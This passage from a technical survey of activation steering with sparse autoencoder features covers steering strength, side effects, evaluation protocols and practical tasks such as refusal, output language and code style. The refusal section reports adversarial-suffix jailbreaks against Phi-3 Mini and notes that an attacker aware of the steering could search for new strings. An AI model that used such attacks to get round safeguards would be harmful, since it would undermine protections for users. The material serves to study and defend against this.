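| Soo and colleagues, nine topics, Gemma-2-2B | 20 texts | 0.220 | 0.470 |
| Soo and colleagues, nine topics, Gemma-2-9B | 20 texts | 0.273 | 0.398 |
| Zhao and colleagues, difference-in-means | 290–1,000 pairs | 19.7% | 19.0–23.3% |
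| Zhao and colleagues, linear probe | 290–1,000 pairs | 17.3% | 12.3–16.3% |
| Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), paths | about 10,700 examples | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), feedback | about 1,500 examples | 21.1% | 25.4% |

With hundreds of labelled examples or more, features add at most a few percentage points, and they make linear probes worse. Features helped most when there were only twenty texts. That makes sense, because an average of so few texts picks up a lot of incidental wording, which a dictionary trained on millions of tokens can help filter out. But Soo's method also relies on the map fitted to 50,000 steering vectors, so the gain can't all be attributed to the dictionary. Nobody has yet tested one method with different amounts of labelled data, which would show how much is needed before features stop helping.

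### What the list of features reveals

The labels and weights of the features in a steering vector show what it represents, which can't be seen from the raw vector. In He's sentiment vector for Llama, the largest weight, −6.76, belongs to a feature labelled as negative sentiment towards characters in films. Other features concern achievements in entertainment, punctuation and legal injunctions. These labels show that the vector represents film reviews as well as sentiment, so anyone planning to use it on other text, such as customer complaints, should test it there first.

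The lists also contain features that are hard to explain. In Soo's ten-feature list for praise, the largest weight went to a feature for sentence openings and the fifth largest to one for mathematical notation. *Information-Theoretic Design* selected features for a safety task, and four of the ten most influential responded to dangerous content or to phrases that signal agreement or refusal. The other six responded to phrases such as "Thank you for sharing". Such features may be noise, wrongly labelled or a real part of the behaviour, and only steering without them can show which.

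Someone who builds a steering vector from a list of features can remove the ones that look irrelevant. Mayne and colleagues mention an earlier experiment on GPT-2 XL in which doing so sometimes improved the vector. In a case study in *Explaining and Steering Large Language Model Behavior via Sparse Autoencoders* (Gerlach, 2026), building the vector from a small set of checked features reduced the unwanted topics it picked up from its example texts. This kind of editing is practical with the eight features in one of Soo's mixtures, but hardly with the thousands that Zhao's team kept on Llama.

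## Setting the strength and checking for side effects

Checking a list of features determines a steering vector's direction but not its strength. Depending on the strength, the same vector can have no visible effect, introduce the intended subject, or ruin the text.

### The same push on different tokens

Simple addition uses the same vector at every token, but activations vary in length. Suppose the vector is perpendicular to the activation, which is nearly true of unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the activation has length n and the vector has length c, their sum has length √(n² + c²) by the Pythagorean theorem, and its cosine similarity to the original activation is n/√(n² + c²).

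Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured activations at layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B. The average length was 1,577 on prompt tokens and about 840 on tokens the model had written. A perpendicular vector of length 1,000 changes them as follows:

| Activation length | New length | New length ÷ old | Cosine with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,577 | 1,867 | 1.18 | 0.84 |
| 840 | 1,306 | 1.55 | 0.64 |

The cosine shows how much of the original activation remains. Later layers rescale each activation to a standard length before using it, so its original content shrinks to 84% of its former size in the first case and 64% in the second. The same setting therefore disturbs activations on the model's own words much more than those on the prompt.

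Even an average over prompt tokens can mislead, so the median would be a safer guide. When the pair steered with a vector of length 1,000 and averaged over prompt tokens, they got a length ratio of 1.57 and a cosine of 0.64, close to the second row. A few very long activations, perhaps at the opening markers, probably raised the mean length well above that of a typical token. The pair attribute the result to the shorter activations on generated tokens, but their average did not include those tokens.

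Models differ even more than tokens do. The average prompt activation had a length of 772 in Gemma-2-2B and only 35 in Llama-3.1-8B, so a strength of 10 is 29% of the average length in Llama and less than 1% in Qwen. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) handles this by scaling the push to each activation:

x′ = x + α‖x‖v

Here v has length 1, and the tests cover α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. With a perpendicular vector, α = 0.5 gives a cosine of 0.89 at every token in every model. The geometric disturbance is therefore the same size, but the effect on the text can still differ.

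### Why too much strength causes repetition

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out what happens as the strength rises. They used a simplified language model in which steering changes each token's score in proportion to the strength. The probability of token z is then

p_α(z) ∝ p(z) · e^{αM(z)}

where p(z) is its probability without steering and M(z) measures how strongly the vector favours it. Suppose the model is choosing between "the", "boat" and "sail", and a sailing vector favours them by 0, 2 and 3:

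| Strength | "the" | "boat" | "sail" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

The probability of "boat" first rises as that of "the" falls, then falls as that of "sail" rises. Any token's probability rises while its M is above the current probability-weighted average over all tokens, and falls once the average exceeds its M. The strength at which a token peaks depends on the starting probabilities, so the best strength varies with the prompt. The team saw the same rise and fall in real models, where a few tokens eventually dominated.

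At very high strengths, the added vector is so much larger than the original activation that the scores approach those the vector alone would produce, whatever the prompt. This explains why a model steered far too hard repeats one word in reply to every request. The proof covers real transformers and any vector added at every token, so it applies to decoder directions too. The team's other results cover only difference-in-means vectors.

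The damage grows with the square of the steering strength when the strength is near zero, so doubling a small strength roughly quadruples the rise in prediction loss. The team confirmed this relationship on a million tokens of web text. They conclude that steering always harms overall performance, but they measure performance by how well the model predicts ordinary text, and steering is meant to change what the model writes. The quadratic relationship matters more in practice, because it means the concept can appear at strengths where the damage is still small.

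That range can be narrow. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) added difference-in-means vectors at the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B. All 313 responses were coherent at strength 1, but only 63 were coherent at strength 3, and only 4 at strength 5. A search that tried only these strengths could miss a good setting between 1 and 3.

### Bias features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Durmus and colleagues looked for a usable range of steering strengths. They tested 29 features related to social bias and political views from the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, varying the steering factor from −20 to 20. They measured the model's knowledge with MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and PubMedQA, which covers medical research. Accuracy was highest between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. To their surprise,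 the range was the same for all 29 features.

Within this range, some features did what their labels suggest. Raising a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and raising one for left-wing ideologies lowered it by 47%. Others did not, such as a feature labelled "gender bias awareness", which raised the model's gender bias score by 10%, perhaps because it drew attention to gender everywhere.

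Steering also changed answers on unrelated topics. The same gender feature raised the age bias score by 13%, although it doesn't necessarily respond to text about age bias. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. These changes occurred at strengths that did little damage to knowledge test scores, so a general capability test can't rule out side effects on opinions and biases.

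The best result came from a feature for "multiple perspectives and balance". Steering with it at a factor of 5 cut the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, with no loss of accuracy on the bias test. The effect of a feature for political neutrality is harder to judge. It raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%. The team interprets this as neutrality, but a model guessing between two answers would also reach 50%.

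The team tested only multiple-choice answers, estimated from ten samples per question, so they could have missed damage to longer writing. They applied steering to the question as well as the reply. In a small comparison, prompting had side effects similar to those of steering with features, which suggests that some side effects come from links between opinions in the model rather than from steering itself.

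### The steering grid

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that researchers usually test a feature's label with too few settings. The standard check amplifies one feature at one strength. They instead use a grid that combines a range of positive and negative strengths with three kinds of vector: a single feature, several features together, and random directions of matching size.

One feature in Qwen3-1.7B was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it responded to phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts". Turning it up made disclaimers less common, the opposite of what the label suggests. When asked questions such as "Are you sentient?", the unsteered model gave a disclaimer in 87.5% of replies. At a strength of +500, that fell to 34.4%, and the model began to write like a philosopher, describing itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". At +1,000, there were no disclaimers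 and the text repeated itself.

The steering that changed the voice also damaged most of the replies. Only 12 of the 96 replies at +500 had a varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word phrase, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Steering against a similar feature in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner result. At −200, every reply used a collective "we", compared with 5.6% without steering, and the text was about as varied as normal. But 61% of the replies still contained a disclaimer, so the new voice often appeared alongside the old one.

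Nobody knows how common such switches are. The pair screened 50 features in Qwen and found no further convincing case, but Qwen's text was already breaking down at the strengths that changed its voice.

In the same grid, suppressing the disclaimer feature alone at −500 left recipes and tyre-changing instructions readable, as did suppressing only a feature for philosophy of mind or only one for wonder. Suppressing all three together produced the placeholder text described earlier, including a tomato soup recipe with the ingredient "Tomato Vc. 100+".

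Part of the difference is simply the size of the push. Three nearly perpendicular vectors of length 500 add up to one of about 956, so the fairer comparison is with a single feature at −1,000:

| Vector in Qwen3-1.7B | Outputs with placeholders | Outputs flagged for breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Three chosen features, −500 each | 7 of 72 | 4.2% |
| Philosophy feature alone, −1,000 | 1 of 90 | 4.4% |
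| Five other sets of three features, −500 each | 0 of 360 | 8.3% to 54.2% |
| 50 random directions, −1,000 | 6 of 2,400 | 8.5% |

The placeholders depend on which features are suppressed, since other sets of three with the same combined length never produced them. But those other sets did more damage by the ordinary measure, and random directions also did some damage. The evidence that suppressing three features does something a single larger push can't is thin, with only 7 cases against 1. On Llama-3.1-8B, pushing against one feature reduced word variety about as much as a push of the same size against three.

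Someone who steers with several features should measure the length of the combined vector, because they can learn little about it by testing each feature at its own setting.

### Measures that miss damaged text

The breakdown flag in that table marks any text that has fewer than 20 characters, a word repeated at least six times in a row, or a run of at least 21 identical characters. A text can avoid all three and still recycle the same few phrases, so the pair also divided the number of different words in each text by its total number of words. "The boat and the sail and the boat" has four different words out of eight, so its ratio is 0.5. They then compared each steered ratio with the unsteered ratio on the same prompts.

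| Steering | Push as share of average activation length | Flagged | Word variety (unsteered = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, disclaimer feature, −500 | 32% | 0% | 0.94 |
| Qwen, disclaimer feature, +500 | 32% | 0% | 0.46 |
| Qwen, three features, +500 each | 61% | 0% | 0.35 |
| Qwen, three features, −1,000 each | 121% | 30.6% | 0.95 |
| Gemma, disclaimer feature, −200 | 26% | 0% | 0.98 |
| Llama, AI capabilities feature, +10 | 29% | 0% | 1.09 |

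The rules and the word-variety measure catch different problems, so neither can replace the other. Turning up three features in Qwen cut word variety to about a third of normal, but the rules flagged no outputs. Pushing the same three down hard left word variety looking normal, but the rules flagged nearly a third of the outputs. A relative strength is only a starting point, since pushes of about 30% in the table left the text varied in some cases and badly repetitive in another.

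The Llama results are the best evidence that strong steering can leave text intact. Turning up the AI capabilities feature brought that feature's vocabulary into 50% to 80% of replies about recipes, engines and tyres, and 83% of those replies passed the stricter test for varied words and unrepeated phrases. Llama's dictionary was the only one of the three trained on the instruction-tuned model, which may have helped, but the models differ in too many other ways to tell.

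Researchers often measure fluency with perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a language model to predict. Nonsense usually scores badly, but text stuck in a loop scores well because each repetition is easy to predict. When the pair increased the strength of all three features in Qwen, the text at +1,000 was more predictable to the unsteered model than the text at +500, even though every output at +1,000 had been flagged as broken and none at +500 had.

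*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that steering failed in two ways. Qwen2.5 drifted into Chinese, with perplexity above 2,400, while Gemma-3 collapsed into predictable repetition, with low perplexity. In Gemma-2-2B, perplexity fell slightly as steering grew stronger, and the study suggests that steering may have made the text more coherent. But repetition can also lower perplexity, as Gemma-3 showed, so the fall alone is poor evidence of coherence.

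Length can distort these measures. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method of steering towards compassion lengthened replies from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at high strength. Longer texts normally repeat more words, so word variety can be compared fairly only between passages of equal length. For a similar reason, the study calculated its other measures on the first 50 tokens, although this would miss a reply that starts well and later starts repeating itself.

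### One vector with four effects

People who sweep steering strength often rely on the linear representation hypothesis, so they expect a higher strength to produce more of the same effect. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that violates this expectation. At each of four strengths, it steers the model towards a different task, and only that task. One of the tasks is writing with negative sentiment.

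In a second experiment, he trained two vectors that each steer towards a different task. Their sum steers towards an unrelated third task instead of the first two together, so adding vectors does not always combine their effects.

An obvious objection is that these vectors are unnatural. Hewitt found them by gradient descent, and an optimiser with thousands of numbers to adjust can exploit quirks of the network that would not affect decoder directions or averages of activations. He sees no reason to call those other vectors more natural. He argues that averages in such large spaces are odd too, and that vectors found by gradient descent steer better with less loss of quality. He asks anyone who relies on the distinction to define naturalness in a way that excludes his examples.

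The reply's demand for a definition is fair, but good steering doesn't show that a vector represents anything the model normally uses. Hewitt's examples prove that a model can respond in completely different ways at different points along one line. They don't show how often this happens with features, and he accepts that some directions may behave linearly. The disclaimer features are weaker examples, but nobody optimised them to change their effect with strength. Testing a vector at one strength is therefore not enough to support a claim about another strength, and testing two vectors separately is not enough to support a claim about their sum.

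### Variation between prompts

Even at a fixed strength, steering can work on average but backfire on some prompts. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, using difference-in-means vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they subtracted the model's score for the other answer from its score for the answer that showed the behaviour. They repeated this at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the difference as strength increased. The slope, which they call steerability, is positive if the vector works as intended.

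If the slope is 2 on 60% of questions and −1 on the rest, the average of 0.8 looks like success even though the vector steers the model the wrong way on the other 40%. In several of the real sets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope.

Some of the variation came from the answer format. The team had randomised whether A or B stood for the target behaviour, so the vector should not have favoured either letter. Steering nevertheless worked better for one letter than the other, and which letter worked better differed between behaviours. The effect also depended on whether the target answer was "Yes" or "No". In many sets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

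The team also added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked on the original prompts usually still worked, but less well on average. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the added instructions. This is a drawback, because people mostly want steering for behaviour that the model wouldn't otherwise show.

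A later paper, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), found that rewording the examples used to build the vector does not solve the problem. It compared vectors built with different types of prompt. All of them helped on average, but each shifted the model in the wrong direction on between 29% and 43% of test questions. The vector is the average of the activation differences between paired examples, and it is more reliable when those differences point in similar directions, which people can check before steering.

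These studies measure changes in the scores of answers, and a small shift in the wrong direction may not change the answer a model gives. They also didn't test features, so the failure rates may not apply to feature steering. Still, feature steering needs the same prompt-by-prompt check, because an average score for a sailing feature could also hide requests where steering does harm.

A vector's effect depends on the kind of prompt as well as its wording. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, applied the same vectors at the same strength while four models answered questionnaires about risk and performed risky tasks. Largely separate directions controlled the models' answers and their behavior. A vector that makes a model describe itself as cautious may therefore do little to make it act cautiously, and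 a questionnaire would not reveal the failure.

### Adapting the strength to the input

If the right strength depends on the prompt and the token, the code could adjust it as the model writes. Clamping already does this in a simple way, since it adds less where the feature is active. Other methods use different signals:

- *The change in the next word.* *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes a method called Dynamic Activation Composition. At each token, the code compares the model's predictions with no steering and with a strong trial push. It steers weakly if the two are similar and more strongly if they differ, up to a fixed limit.
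- *The presence of the behaviour.* In a method called ACT, a trained detector reads the activation, and the code pushes harder when the detector finds little of the wanted behaviour.
- *The activation's own values.* *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) selects individual numbers in the activation and scales each in proportion to its current value. This adapts to the input, but it can do little to introduce something when the relevant numbers are close to zero.
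- *The position in the reply.* The strength can fall steadily to zero, decay exponentially, or apply only to the first few tokens. In the shortest version, the code steers only the last prompt token. Later tokens can still draw on that edited activation in the layers above.

A rule that weakens the steering after the opening could help prevent loops, because the words already written tend to keep the text on the subject. Rules based on current activity can adapt to each prompt, unlike a fixed schedule.

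Adaptive methods still have settings to choose, such as the upper limit or the speed of decay. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier methods because people still have to generate and score text repeatedly to choose these settings. Methods that compare steered and unsteered predictions also have to run the model twice for every token.

Building the rule into the weights takes less compute. GPT-6 Astra did this when researchers asked it to improve the mathematics of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that often got stuck in loops. Zhi Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) showed in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* that Astra's edit amounts to steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activation. Training a second vector to set the strength improved the result further. Heyman and Vandeputte's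 trained edit, which matched or outperformed prompting on AxBench, has almost the same form, so learning when to steer looks more promising than searching for one strength that suits every token.

### A test protocol

The following tests check for the failures above. They are for someone who has already chosen a feature or combination of features and wants to know whether it is safe to use.

1. *Sweep the strength.* Express the push as a share of the median activation length at the chosen layer. Try about ten values in each direction on 20 varied requests, with small steps where the text starts to change. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the strength at which the output clearly breaks down, then searching below it for the setting that brings in most of the concept within a fixed limit on damage. If several features are involved, sweep the combined vector.
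2. *Compare with random directions.* At the best two or three strengths, repeat the test with at least ten random vectors of the same length. Check that they also give a similar cosine with the original activation. If the random vectors cause the same change, the feature doesn't deserve credit for it. If only the feature causes damage, lowering the strength may not be enough, and another feature may be a better choice.
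3. *Check other abilities.* *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* recommends small versions of standard benchmarks and a measure of how well the steered model predicts high-quality conversations. Add tests for subjects close to the target, as a gender feature can also affect answers about age. Include tasks with long answers, because multiple-choice tests can miss damage to writing.
4. *Check the text in several ways.* Record repeated words, repeated phrases, reply length and word variety, and compare passages of equal length with unsteered replies to the same requests. Read a random sample at each strength that passes. Low perplexity should not count as proof of fluency.
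5. *Use new prompts for the final test.* Fix the feature, strength and scoring rule first. Then test requests that played no part in any earlier choice, including long conversations, other formats and instructions that conflict with the steering. Report the share of requests on which steering made things worse, as well as the average.

The final test needs many prompts, because even if 50 independent replies contain no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 7%. Replies to the same prompt are not independent, so 100 different prompts answered once each give better evidence than ten prompts answered ten times each.

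## Results on practical tasks

A feature can pass all of these tests and still work no better than a prompt on a practical task. Only a few studies have tried feature steering on such tasks, and their results range from no effect to a clear improvement over the obvious alternatives.

### Correcting missed medical hazards

*Interpretability without actionability* tested whether steering could improve a model's triage, its ability to spot patients who need urgent attention. Physicians labelled 400 short cases and patient messages, 144 of which described a hazard such as an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B read each text and wrote advice. It caught 65 of the hazards and missed 79.

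A linear probe on the model's activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98. The study concludes that the model often failed to use information present in its activations, which is the kind of error steering ought to fix.

The team trained a dictionary of 16,384 features on layer 14 and found 3,695 that were linked to hazards. They clamped each of the top 20 to its average activation on the hazards the model had caught, then to twice that average. Neither setting made the model catch any of the 79 hazards it had missed, or miss any of the 65 it had caught. Clamping random features had no effect either.

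The study's explanation is that later layers compensated for the change. But the model's advice was easy to change by other means. At layer 23, even a random vector of length 1 corrected 7 misses and disrupted 7 catches. A difference-in-means vector built from caught and missed hazards corrected 19 and disrupted 4 at the highest strength. So the complete lack of effect at layer 14 probably has more to do with the intervention itself, for several possible reasons:

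- *Too little training data.* The dictionary learned from 62,662 tokens, fewer than four per feature. Even the 5-million-token dictionary that Ghosh and colleagues tested shared few features with a well-trained one.
- *Too many active features.* On average 1,455 features were active per token, so 20 of them may have contributed very little to the activation.
- *Too little strength.* Clamping a feature to its average adds almost nothing where the feature is already near that level. Templeton's team usually had to go beyond a feature's maximum.
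- *A fault in the code.* The study describes rebuilding the activation through the decoder. With such a poor dictionary, that step alone should have altered some replies unless the code added the error back.

The evidence that the model represented the answers internally is also weaker than it looks. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that only distinguished physician-written texts from real patient messages would have an AUROC of 0.83. The probe also reached 0.96 at the first layer, before the model had done much processing. The probe and the chosen features may therefore have responded partly to writing style.

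The scoring may have missed some hazards that the model caught. The team counted a hazard as caught only if the reply contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call 911" or "call your doctor", so "contact the patient's healthcare provider" didn't count. With a broader list, the share of hazards counted as caught rose from 45% to 73%.

The study is therefore weak evidence of what a well-trained dictionary could do. But the other methods didn't solve the problem either. The difference-in-means vector left 76% of the misses uncorrected. The team also tried Steerling-8B, a model built around 33,732 named concepts that people can turn up or down. The best setting, suppressing hazard concepts, corrected 17 of 85 misses but disrupted 25 of 47 catches, which was no better than changing random concepts.

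### Choosing the output language

Steering has worked better for controlling which language a model writes in. Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, look for features that respond to one language, using only text in that language:

1. Take about 100 sentences in the target language, such as German.
2. For each sentence, make a sequence of random tokens of similar length.
3. List the features that are active in every German sentence.
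4. Remove those that are also active in every random sequence.

The random sequences filter out features that are active on almost any text, such as those for punctuation and spaces. Usually fewer than five features remain. The steering vector is the sum of the strongest of these, each weighted by its average activation on the German sentences. Without the filter, the steering score was about one nineteenth as high.

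The team tested the vectors on Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the first task, the prompt asked for a translation from English without naming the target language, so the vector had to supply it. The score multiplies the share of outputs in the right language by BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. In the second task, the model read an English passage and had to answer a question in the target language, and the score was the word overlap with a reference answer. These are averages over the three models:

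| Method | Translation, 12 languages | Answers, 5 languages |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.6 | 13.2 |
| Difference-in-means | 20.5 | 18.9 |
| LangFIR | 21.8 | 19.4 |
| Naming the language in the prompt | 30.8 | 10.8 |

LangFIR had the highest average of the eight steering methods on both tasks. However, its lead over difference-in-means was small, and difference-in-means gave better answers on Gemma 3 4B. LangFIR's main advantage is that it needs much less data. The difference-in-means vectors used parallel sentences in several languages, while LangFIR worked about as well with 10 German sentences as with 100.

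Naming the language in the prompt worked much better than steering for translation. It failed on the second task, where the models almost always answered in English. Wong and colleagues suspect that the long English passage outweighed the instruction. The instruction came before the passage, so repeating it afterwards might have helped, and would be easier than steering.

Removing a language's top two features made Llama worse at predicting text in that language but hardly affected its predictions in other languages. English was the exception, perhaps because these models use many of the same features for English and for general concepts.

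### Strengthening refusals

Steering a model to refuse harmful requests is harder, because it has to keep answering harmless ones. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this on Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft. They asked it how to make a Molotov cocktail and collected the 52 features active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They clamped each one to 12 on 250 test prompts and chose the feature that increased refusals of harmful requests the most.

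The table shows the results for that feature. The first two columns use Wild Guard, a set of harmful and harmless prompts that includes many disguised requests. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Setting | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
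| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| Clamped to 12 only on flagged prompts | 85.9% | 9.1% | 66.2% | 84.7% |

Steering made the model refuse far more harmful requests than the safety instruction did, but it damaged unrelated abilities. The steered model's test scores fell because it made more mistakes, and on MMLU it chose option C far too often. The team found no refusals in the answers, so refusals don't explain the lower scores. Turning up a feature for philosophy lowered some scores even more and led the model to claim that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles, so the problem isn't specific to refusal.

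A small increase in steering strength can also cause a large loss of capability. With one feature in Llama 3.1 8B, raising the clamp from 2.5 to 3 increased refusals of harmful prompts only from 80% to 82% but cut the GSM8K score from 61% to 7%.

Gentler steering was enough against attacks in which an algorithm chooses a string of odd characters to add to a request so that the model complies. These attacks succeeded 54% of the time on the unsteered Phi-3 Mini and 8% of the time with two refusal features clamped to 5. With this steering, MMLU scores dropped by less than five points and GSM8K scores rose slightly. But the algorithm had chosen the strings for the unsteered model, and an attacker who knew about the steering could search for new ones.

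In the most effective remedy, shown in the last row of the table, a separate classifier read each prompt, and the code steered the model only if the classifier flagged the prompt as harmful. This removed nearly all the damage and kept most of the extra refusals. However, a service with such a classifier could send a standard refusal to every flagged prompt, which would stop at least as many harmful requests without steering. O'Brien and colleagues did not test this alternative. They suggest steering on borderline prompts, where the model might still answer if the request is harmless.

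*REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tries to make the intervention more precise. It argues that adding a refusal feature is often too weak because the features that support the harmful answer stay active. The method first lets the model begin an unsteered reply, then uses an attribution score to find the features that support this reply and sets them to zero for the rest of the text. It also turns up a fixed set of refusal features, but only for the first tokens. Each refusal feature must be more active on refusals than on either ordinary or harmful answers.

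The team tested the method on 900 harmful requests hidden in plausible contexts, such as money laundering presented as a question about crowdfunding a film. They report that it produced far fewer harmful replies and more proper refusals than earlier SAE methods, and that the model kept most of its general ability. Some of the earlier methods looked safe only because their output had become incoherent. As in O'Brien's study, steering only on prompts judged risky reduced the side effects further.

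Later work seems to have reduced the loss, but it's unclear by how much, because the two studies used different models and tests. Ding and colleagues steered base versions of Qwen3.5, which lack the later training that turns a model into an assistant, so their results don't show how much the method would add to a model that already refuses most harmful requests. The method also takes more computing, because the code has to start an unsteered reply and calculate attributions for each prompt.

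*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) steers Qwen3 to refuse every request, harmful or not, and counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry". This tests whether features can cause refusals, but not whether they can make a model safer while keeping it useful.

### Avoiding regular expressions in code

The clearest success was on a problem at Benchify, a company that used language models to write fuzz tests, which check a program by feeding it many generated inputs. The tests were not supposed to contain regular expressions (compact patterns for matching text), but the models kept using them. According to *Sam Marks's Shortform*, Benchify had already tried better prompts and a second model that rewrote the answers. The instructions were long, and changing the prompt to fix one problem tended to cause another.

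*Sieve* (Karvonen, Pai and colleagues, 2024) trained dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a billion tokens of Python code and coding instructions. This is about 16,000 times as much text as the triage study used, but training took only about nine hours on one A100 graphics processor. The researchers found features that detect regular expressions and used them to steer the model away from writing regular expressions. Their method measures how active these features are and shifts the model's activation along their decoder directions by a corresponding amount, so it has little effect when the model is writing other code. It also doesn't need to run the whole autoencoder.

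This worked better than both prompting and steering with probes trained on labelled examples. Marks was surprised that it had so few side effects and gave finer control than a prompt. He thinks it probably succeeded because good examples of the unwanted behaviour were hard to collect and the model struggled to follow so many instructions at once.

He also had doubts about the comparison. He put the chance that the team had been unlucky with their probes at about 30%, and guessed that someone skilled at generating training examples could have beaten the features. He expected the problem to disappear with larger models, which follow detailed instructions better. Other commenters asked why the team had not simply detected regular expressions in the output and regenerated those passages. The team replied that this would be expensive, but had not tested it.

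### Removing objects from images

Image generators offer a similar test, because an object is either visible in a picture or not. In *ESSI*, Baker (2026) compared five ways of choosing features in SDXL-Turbo, a text-to-image model. The task was to remove each of 20 objects, such as birds or horses, from pictures whose prompts asked for them, without changing other pictures. The edit rescales the chosen features in proportion to their activity, so it changes nothing in parts of the image where they are inactive.

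The best method, SAeUron, removed the target object from 94% of pictures. A classifier still recognised the right object in 98% of the other pictures and the right artistic style in 97%. SAeUron chooses which features to steer, and how strongly, by generating and scoring many trial images. Baker's own method, ESSI, instead chooses features with small classifiers that compare the object with its background, which takes about 9,000 times less computing.

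But that saving applies only when ESSI also sets the strength automatically, and in that setting it removed just 68% of the objects. With a strength found from trial images, it removed 83% and used about an eighth of SAeUron's total computation. The trial prompts covered the same objects and styles as the final test, so both methods might do somewhat worse on new kinds of pictures.

Baker also used the features to add objects. In the best single result, from ESSI, the classifier's score for the new object changed 2.6 times as much as its scores for other objects. That measure doesn't confirm that the object became visible, so the evidence for removing objects is stronger.

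### What separates the successes from the failures

| Task | What had to change | Where the edit applied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | A judgement about danger | Throughout | No effect |
| Output language | The form of the text | Throughout | Slightly better than difference-in-means; better than a prompt on one task of two |
| Refusal, always on | Whether to answer | Throughout | More refusals than a prompt, but large losses elsewhere |
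| Refusal, with a classifier | Whether to answer | Flagged prompts | Most of the gain, little loss |
| Regular expressions | One construct in code | Where the features were active | Better than the prompts and probes tested |
| Objects in images | One visible thing | Where the features were active | Up to 94% removed, little damage |

Steering worked best when the target was narrow and visible in the output. A language or a regular expression is easy to recognise, and a few features can account for most of it. Advice about a patient requires combining several facts, such as a drug, a dose and a pregnancy. A general danger feature may make the model sound more alarmed without helping it work out which patients are in danger. Opinions also seem hard to target, since Durmus and colleagues found that steering one shifted others.

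The evidence for steering only when needed is stronger than the evidence that steering affects tasks of form and tasks of judgement differently. O'Brien's team compared the same feature at the same strength with and without the classifier, whereas the evidence on form and judgement comes from separate studies that used different models, dictionaries and strengths. The only study in which steering failed on a reasoning task also used by far the weakest dictionary. A fair test would use one well-trained dictionary to steer the same model on both kinds of task.

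Most of the comparisons also leave out a simple alternative. Nobody tested returning a standard refusal to flagged prompts, regenerating code that contained regular expressions, or repeating the language instruction after the passage. Some of the successes might look less impressive beside these alternatives.

### Use in products

There seems to be no public account of a product that relies on steering with SAE features. Benchify had not put the regular-expression system into production when the team discussed it in December 2024, because the company was working on other parts of its software. Golden Gate Claude was a demonstration that lasted 24 hours.

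Goodfire, an interpretability company, came closest to offering feature steering as a service. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* announced a public interface for steering Llama-3-8B, and *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* recommended the approach to software developers as more powerful than prompting or fine-tuning alone. Both pages now carry a February 2026 note that the company has deprecated the interface and the programming access. Goodfire gave no reason in the notes, so the withdrawal isn't evidence that steering failed.

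Companies have also studied related uses. Goodfire worked with the Japanese company Rakuten on detecting personal data with SAE features, which involves reading activations but doesn't change what a model writes. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, whose author works at the office-equipment maker Ricoh, tested question writing on Llama 3.1 8B. The task succeeded more than 90% of the time for four of the seven question types, but only about 60% of the time for questions about scope. The study used an existing set of debate topics and a language model as the judge, and it doesn't describe any use in Ricoh's products.

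## When another source of steering directions is the better choice

The edit x′ = x + αd works the same way whether the direction d comes from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary or another source. Difference-in-means vectors need examples but no dictionary. Other options are to train d by gradient descent, take it from one of the model's neurons, or calculate it with the Jacobian lens. These sources differ in how many examples and how much computation they need, how well they steer, and how easily a person can tell what they add to the model.

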